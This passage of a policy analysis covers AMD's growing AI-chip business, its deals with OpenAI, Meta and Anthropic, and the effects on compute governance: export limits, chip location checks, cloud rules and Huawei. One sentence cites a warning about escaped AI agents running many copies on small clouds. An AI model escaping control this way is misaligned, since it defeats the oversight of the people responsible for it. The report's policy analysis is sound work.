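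This could even lower the total amount of arithmetic the world's chips can do. AMD's MI455X has twelve stacks of memory and Nvidia's Rubin has eight, so the stacks in 1,000 MI455Xs would be enough for 1,500 Rubins. At the designers' peak speeds for 8-bit numbers, the 1,500 Rubins would be about 30% faster in total than the 1,000 MI455Xs. Each MI455X would have more memory, which would make up for some of the difference.

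However, Nvidia's specification requires HBM4 to run about 40% faster than AMD's does, so some stacks that are too slow for Nvidia's Rubin may suit AMD's MI455X. Using them would add to the world's supply of accelerators. AMD's compute dies may also add to supply, because they are made at 2 nanometres and will not compete for TSMC's 3-nanometre output. SemiAnalysis projects that AI chips will take 86% of that output in 2027.

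AMD is already adapting its products to the memory shortage. According to Shan and colleagues, it dropped a plan to give each MI455X up to a terabyte of slower secondary memory, probably because supply was tight. *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in November AMD added a chip with less HBM, the MI450X, for the Helios rack.

A second designer also strengthens TSMC's position. SemiAnalysis calls TSMC a "kingmaker" because it decides which customers receive scarce wafers. AMD's growth gives TSMC one more large customer to choose from, while AMD and Nvidia still have no other manufacturer to use.

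### AMD's largest customers

In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install 6 GW of AMD accelerators over several years and chip generations, with the first gigawatt due to begin in the second half of 2026. In return AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a fixed, nominal price. The first part of the warrant vests with the first gigawatt, and further parts vest as purchases rise towards 6 GW. Vesting also requires AMD's share price to reach certain targets and OpenAI to meet technical and commercial milestones (OpenAI, 2025).

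The warrant works as a rebate paid in shares. OpenAI, or a cloud company working for it, pays AMD for the chips. Once enough capacity is in place and the other conditions are met, OpenAI can buy AMD shares for almost nothing and sell them at the market price. The profit offsets what OpenAI spent on computing. AMD keeps the cash from its chip sales, and its existing shareholders bear the cost of the rebate because they now own a smaller part of the company.

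Shan and colleagues estimate the full rebate at close to 105% of the purchase price, once AMD's shares reach the final target of $600. At that price, 160 million shares are worth $96 billion. 6 GW of Helios racks would cost between $122 billion and $134 billion at the reported $5 million to $5.5 million each, so the rebate would be 72 to 79% of the purchase price. OpenAI probably pays less than the reported price, which would bring the two estimates closer. Either figure is a very large discount, but OpenAI receives all of it only if AMD's shares do very well.

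TensorWave's 457 megawatts equal 7.6% of the 6 GW. TensorWave is the first neocloud that OpenAI and AMD have publicly named under their partnership, according to Dina, but the companies have not said whether its capacity counts towards the 6 GW or the warrant. If it does, OpenAI would receive a proportional share of the warrant, about 12 million AMD shares worth $7.3 billion at the $600 target, as a rebate on racks that TensorWave has to pay for.

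Meta has a similar warrant, and AMD says the two companies are designing systems together for gigawatt-scale use. But most of Meta's MI455X orders are for a version with half as many compute dies and memory stacks. Meta chose it for recommender systems, which select posts and advertisements. Shan and colleagues say that Meta's frontier laboratory has no interest in this version, so these orders will raise AMD's market share but add little to frontier compute.

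Anthropic agreed in July 2026 to install up to 2 GW of MI455X chips, according to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026). The companies will also do joint engineering, using Anthropic's Claude models to speed up work on AMD's software. Microsoft will install Helios racks too, and Shan and colleagues expect OpenAI to be the main user of them. If they are right, demand from OpenAI will account for Microsoft's order as well as OpenAI's own and TensorWave's.

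### How far Helios has got

All of these agreements depend on AMD producing Helios racks in large numbers. Shan and colleagues reported in July 2026 that production had started slowly. That same week, AMD said Helios was in full production and promised shipments by the end of the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026).

AMD appears to have kept that promise, at least for the first racks. On its November earnings call, chief executive Lisa Su said that volume shipments of the MI455X chip had begun in the third quarter. 杨 (2026), in *AMD苏姿丰：预计Helios机柜的交付将在四季度放量*, a Chinese news report on the call, adds that the first Helios racks were already running at Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Su expected a much larger rollout in the fourth quarter, as Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro and other equipment makers began deliveries.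 Hsiao (2026), in *AMD expands server CPU ambitions*, reports the first revenue from Helios shipments.

This is earlier than outside analysts expected in the summer, and it makes TensorWave's promise of first capacity in the first half of 2027 more believable. But AMD has not said how many racks it has shipped. Kovar (2026) reported in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* that AMD's data-centre revenue nearly doubled to $8.5 billion in the third quarter, but that this figure includes ordinary server processors, whose sales more than doubled.

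AMD expects total revenue of about $17 billion in the fourth quarter, $3.6 billion more than in the third. If all of that increase came from Helios, it would equal the reported price of roughly 700 racks, which would draw some 170 megawatts. TensorWave alone needs around 1,900 racks for OpenAI. Shan and colleagues could therefore still be right about a slow ramp, even though the first racks arrived on time.

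### Who gains from the competition

Competition from AMD has already improved Nvidia's product. According to Shan and colleagues, Nvidia raised Rubin's memory speed well above the industry standard because AMD's MI455X would otherwise have been clearly ahead. This benefits every Rubin buyer, even those who never own an AMD chip. OpenAI's warrant is another sign of competition, since AMD would be unlikely to offer such a discount to a customer with no alternative.

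By May 2026, though, overall hourly rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30% that year, and Epoch AI named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. Prices might have risen further without AMD, but while memory is in short supply, AMD cannot produce enough chips to force prices down across the market.

The discounts also favour very large buyers. OpenAI and Meta receive AMD shares because they can order gigawatts of chips, which a company that rents a few hundred cannot do. In 2024, most of AMD's accelerators went to Meta and Microsoft. Nvidia's sales are concentrated too. Epoch AI notes that four or five customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue.

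Both designers also help finance purchases of their own chips, which can replace one dependence with another. OpenAI becomes less reliant on Nvidia, but the warrant rewards it for buying more from AMD and gives it a financial interest in AMD's share price.

The case for AMD as a check on Nvidia is strongest for the few laboratories that can order from both. OpenAI and Anthropic can now bargain with two chip designers as well as with Google and Amazon, and better terms would help them keep growing faster than everyone else. In an example from Epoch AI, the two start with a fifth of the world's AI computing power and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples, which would give them two-fifths after two and a half years and about four-fifths within five. Component shortages could slow that growth, but AMD has promised up to 8 GW of its new supply to the two companies.

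## What a second chip designer changes for compute governance

Compute governance steers AI development through rules on the chips and data centres it needs, instead of directly regulating the companies that train the most capable models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for it. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to see, whereas a large stock of chips fills buildings, draws a lot of power and comes from a handful of suppliers. A government can therefore find out who has the chips, influence who gets them and cut off a company that breaks the rules.

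The case for compute governance rests on four premises: frontier AI needs many specialised chips, few firms supply them, laws can bind those firms, and officials can track the chips or their use after the sale.

AMD's growth adds a supplier but does not change how many chips a model needs. The same laws can cover both AMD and Nvidia, because both have their headquarters in Santa Clara, California, and both rely on TSMC. Difficulties are more likely to arise after the sale, because any tracking function has to work on both companies' chips, and a customer who dislikes one company's conditions can buy from the other.

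### Where the rules stand

Much of the relevant US law may change within weeks. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. This was the last approval they needed to join the package, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The bills are not law yet. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but measures in an early draft may still be removed. Last year Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to have a similar measure taken out.

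| Kind of control | Status on 5 December 2026 | What AMD's growth changes |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on foundries and chipmaking equipment | Export rules in force; MATCH Act pending in the defence bill | Almost nothing |
| Export limits by chip performance | In force; AI Overwatch Act pending in the defence bill | Officials must assess a second range of chips |
| Location checks on chips | Nvidia plans to require them of some customers; Chip Security Act pending in the defence bill | A second company must build and maintain them |
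| Duties on clouds and their suppliers | Remote-access rule issued in November; Remote Access Security Act and Cloud Security Act not enacted | Little, since the number of clouds matters more |

### Foundries and equipment

Controls on foundries work the same way whether Nvidia or AMD wins the order. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department told foundries to presume that an advanced processor falls under its AI chip controls unless a trusted designer or packaging company shows otherwise. The aim was to stop restricted buyers from ordering chips through unknown intermediaries. AMD is a well-known designer with a long history at TSMC, so its larger orders don't make that check harder.

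The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of foundry equipment from ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and give partner governments 150 days to align their own controls. Faisal reports that negotiators have softened the servicing rules. An earlier version banned servicing restricted tools in China, but ASML and similar companies could now do it with US permission. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's expected revenue this year.

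### Export limits by performance

US export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The formula applies to any designer's chip. Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 were slowed down to fit under the limits for China, and in April 2025 the US government imposed a licence requirement on both.

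In January 2026 the Commerce Department opened case-by-case review for sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify:

H200: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

MI325X: 2,615 × 8 ≈ 20,900

The MI325X, the chip in TensorWave's large training cluster, is less than 1% below the limit and about a third faster than Nvidia's H200 on the same measure. The limit therefore lets AMD offer a more powerful chip than Nvidia can, at least until Nvidia designs one closer to the limit. With two designers, officials have to check what a limit permits in two product ranges.

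A second designer also weakens any restraint that depends on one company's choice. According to Faisal, Nvidia has stopped selling the H200s for which it has Chinese licences, but that does not stop AMD from applying to sell the MI325X. A legal ban would cover both companies. The AI Overwatch Act, which applies to Nvidia and other chipmakers, would block sales of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

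*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that the two companies were lobbying the White House to remove or soften the China provisions in the defence bill. AMD's growth gives the industry a second large company with the same interest in selling to China.

### Checking where chips are

Export limits do little if buyers can smuggle the chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December that computers containing his company's chips are being smuggled into China.

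One remedy is to have the chip report its location. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, which puts an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply after one thousandth of a second means that the chip is at most about 100 kilometres of cable away. Network delays can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not two data centres in the same city.

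The signed reply is a form of attestation, in which hardware proves its identity and often which software it runs. Attestation alone would not show where a Helios rack is. AMD would also need timing servers near the places where customers may use its chips, a record of where each chip is supposed to be, and a procedure for chips that stop responding.

Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. It gave no start date. The tool covers over 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which is probably fewer than TensorWave's OpenAI sites alone would hold.

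Competition could do the most damage to this requirement. A foreign neocloud that does not want Nvidia's software can order from AMD, unless AMD requires something similar. Nvidia would then lose sales because it had been more careful, which would give it a reason to make the tool less demanding. Both firms could end up with weaker controls than they would accept if each knew the other had to match them.

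The Chip Security Act would largely keep customers from seeking out the company with the easier check, because it would hold AMD and Nvidia to the same requirement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which covers "any covered integrated circuit product" that reaches a foreign country. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be a location signal or periodic inspections. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that predictable inspections give smugglers time to prepare and that a deadline of up to a year after enactment is too slow. Both problems would affect AMD and Nvidia equally. But if Commerce accepted signals from one company and paper inventories from the other, customers could again choose the easier check.

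Companies can also weaken a rule by arguing that it is impossible to follow. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, that they could meet the requirements. Foster said they never put this in writing. A second designer can help the regulator here, because once one company has a working system in customers' data centres, its rival will find it hard to claim that nobody can build one.

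The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a different objection, that compulsory location functions would make the chips less secure. A second designer would give security reviewers two systems to examine instead of one, but a flaw in one system would not expose every accelerator in the world. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the act, replies that location checks can protect customers' privacy and would let the government approve more exports, because officials could spot diverted chips. Without the checks, it argues, the government must either restrict sales broadly, which sends buyers to Chinese suppliers, or accept more smuggling.

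### Clouds and their customers

For years US export law largely did not cover rented computing. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, concluded that providing computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to its regulations. A Chinese company could therefore use chips it could not buy by renting them in a third country.

BIS (2026) issued a rule in mid-November to narrow that gap. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use its advanced chips to provide more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule takes effect on publication, before the public comment period ends, although some companies have 90 days to comply with parts of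 it.

The threshold is much lower than it sounds. It equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100s, or just over one of AMD's new racks:

72 chips × 20,000 trillion operations a second × 8 bits ≈ 11.5 million TPP

A Chinese customer could rent one Helios rack without triggering the requirement, but not two. Because the limit is a total for the customer, a data centre cannot avoid it by mixing AMD and Nvidia chips. Each new generation also takes fewer chips to reach the limit, so BIS will have to decide whether it still wants to control customers of that size.

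The licence requirement applies to exports and transfers abroad, so chips that stay in the United States, such as those planned for TensorWave's OpenAI sites, would not trigger it. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June, would address part of that gap by letting cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Reporting would be voluntary. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would add control of remote access to the export-control statute, which would give the November rule a firmer legal basis. Nvidia says it supports legislation to provide that basis.

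*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and colleagues, proposes that cloud providers secure the computing they supply, keep records, verify what large customers are doing and help enforce the rules. Providers would start with know-your-customer checks, which banks already carry out, to establish who is really renting a large cluster and report the customers that the law covers.

Such duties depend on the number of clouds, which grows no matter who designs the chips. SemiAnalysis tracks 323 providers, and most of those it names as important run on Nvidia hardware. AMD adds to the number when it finances newcomers such as TensorWave, but Nvidia has financed more of them. A few large owners hold most of the world's AI computing power, so a reporting rule with a size threshold would exempt most clouds and still cover most of the chips.

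Sutskever's warning about escaped AI agents makes it harder to justify leaving small clouds out of security rules, because a cloud too small to train a frontier model may still be large enough to run many copies of one. A customer register helps only while the registered customer controls the machines. Chip designers could help by making financing or early deliveries conditional on security standards. AMD has unusual influence over TensorWave, but it also wants the new sites to open quickly.

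### Why Huawei is a different kind of alternative

AMD and Huawei both give buyers an alternative to Nvidia, but they have almost opposite effects for a government that regulates AI through the chip supply. Huawei designs its Ascend accelerators in China, and their main manufacturer is SMIC, a Chinese foundry. The United States put Huawei on its trade blacklist in 2019 and cut it off from TSMC in 2020. The US government cannot order Huawei to build location checks into its chips, and it cannot inspect data centres in China.

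Huawei is not fully independent of foreign suppliers. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a die made by TSMC in one of Huawei's accelerators, despite the cut-off. SMIC still uses foreign chipmaking equipment, and US rules have restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024. The MATCH Act would therefore affect Huawei's output, though the Chip Security Act would not. The Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could break US export rules, but those rules would be difficult to enforce against a customer in China or in a friendly third country.

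Huawei's production so far looks modest beside that of the American designers. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C accelerators in 2026. Each has roughly 80% of an H100's peak speed, so the plan equals about 480,000 H100s, a little over a third of what TensorWave's OpenAI sites would provide. If the world's AI computing power triples again this year, the 910C would supply just over 1% of the increase. The 600,000 figure was a target and excludes Huawei's newer chips, so the company's true share could well be higher. But it suggests that the chokepoint holds for now, and that it would weaken mainly if SMIC obtained better equipment and more memory.

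AMD may help to preserve American leverage over the chip supply. A foreign government that does not want to depend on Nvidia can now buy a competitive chip from another American company. If AMD did not exist, or if American rules became so strict that buyers avoided both companies, Huawei would be a more attractive choice. The number of chip designers therefore matters less to a regulator than where they are headquartered, who makes their chips and whose equipment the foundry uses.

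### Competition policy and the value of few suppliers

Competition authorities usually want more suppliers, while compute governance is easier with fewer. *Compute and Antitrust* (2022), by Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua, argued that competition scholars had paid too little attention to computing power, given the market power of firms along the supply chain. It also described computing power as convenient to regulate, because authorities can detect it and apply remedies to it. Belfield later co-wrote the paper by Sastry and colleagues, which gives the concentration of that supply chain as a reason why governing through chips could work.

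AMD's growth barely tests this conflict, because it adds competition in chip design without changing manufacturing. A successful rival to TSMC would test it more. If Samsung or Intel began making frontier accelerators in large numbers, buyers would gain an alternative and the foundry index would fall sharply. Regulators would have to supervise another company, but it would be in South Korea or the United States, whose governments already take part in chip controls. The added supervision seems minor compared with the benefit of ending the world's dependence on one manufacturer. A rival foundry in China would bring its customers the same commercial benefit but put much of the supply beyond American control.

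Relying on very few suppliers makes a rule easier to apply once it exists, but it can also make the rule harder to pass. A dominant company knows more about its chips than the officials who regulate it, and it has a lot of money to spend on persuading them. Senator Jim Banks told Huang at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill.

The two policies could also conflict over cooperation between AMD and Nvidia. If the companies agreed to refuse chips to clouds with poor security, fewer machines would be exposed, but a competition authority might treat the agreement as two rivals dividing up customers or shutting out a newcomer. Tracking software written by a dominant supplier raises a similar concern, because the supplier could learn a lot about its customers' operations and make it harder for them to switch. A public standard that both designers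 must meet, with the audit data going to the government, would avoid most of these problems. It would also let a third designer enter the market without negotiating its safety conditions with Nvidia or AMD.
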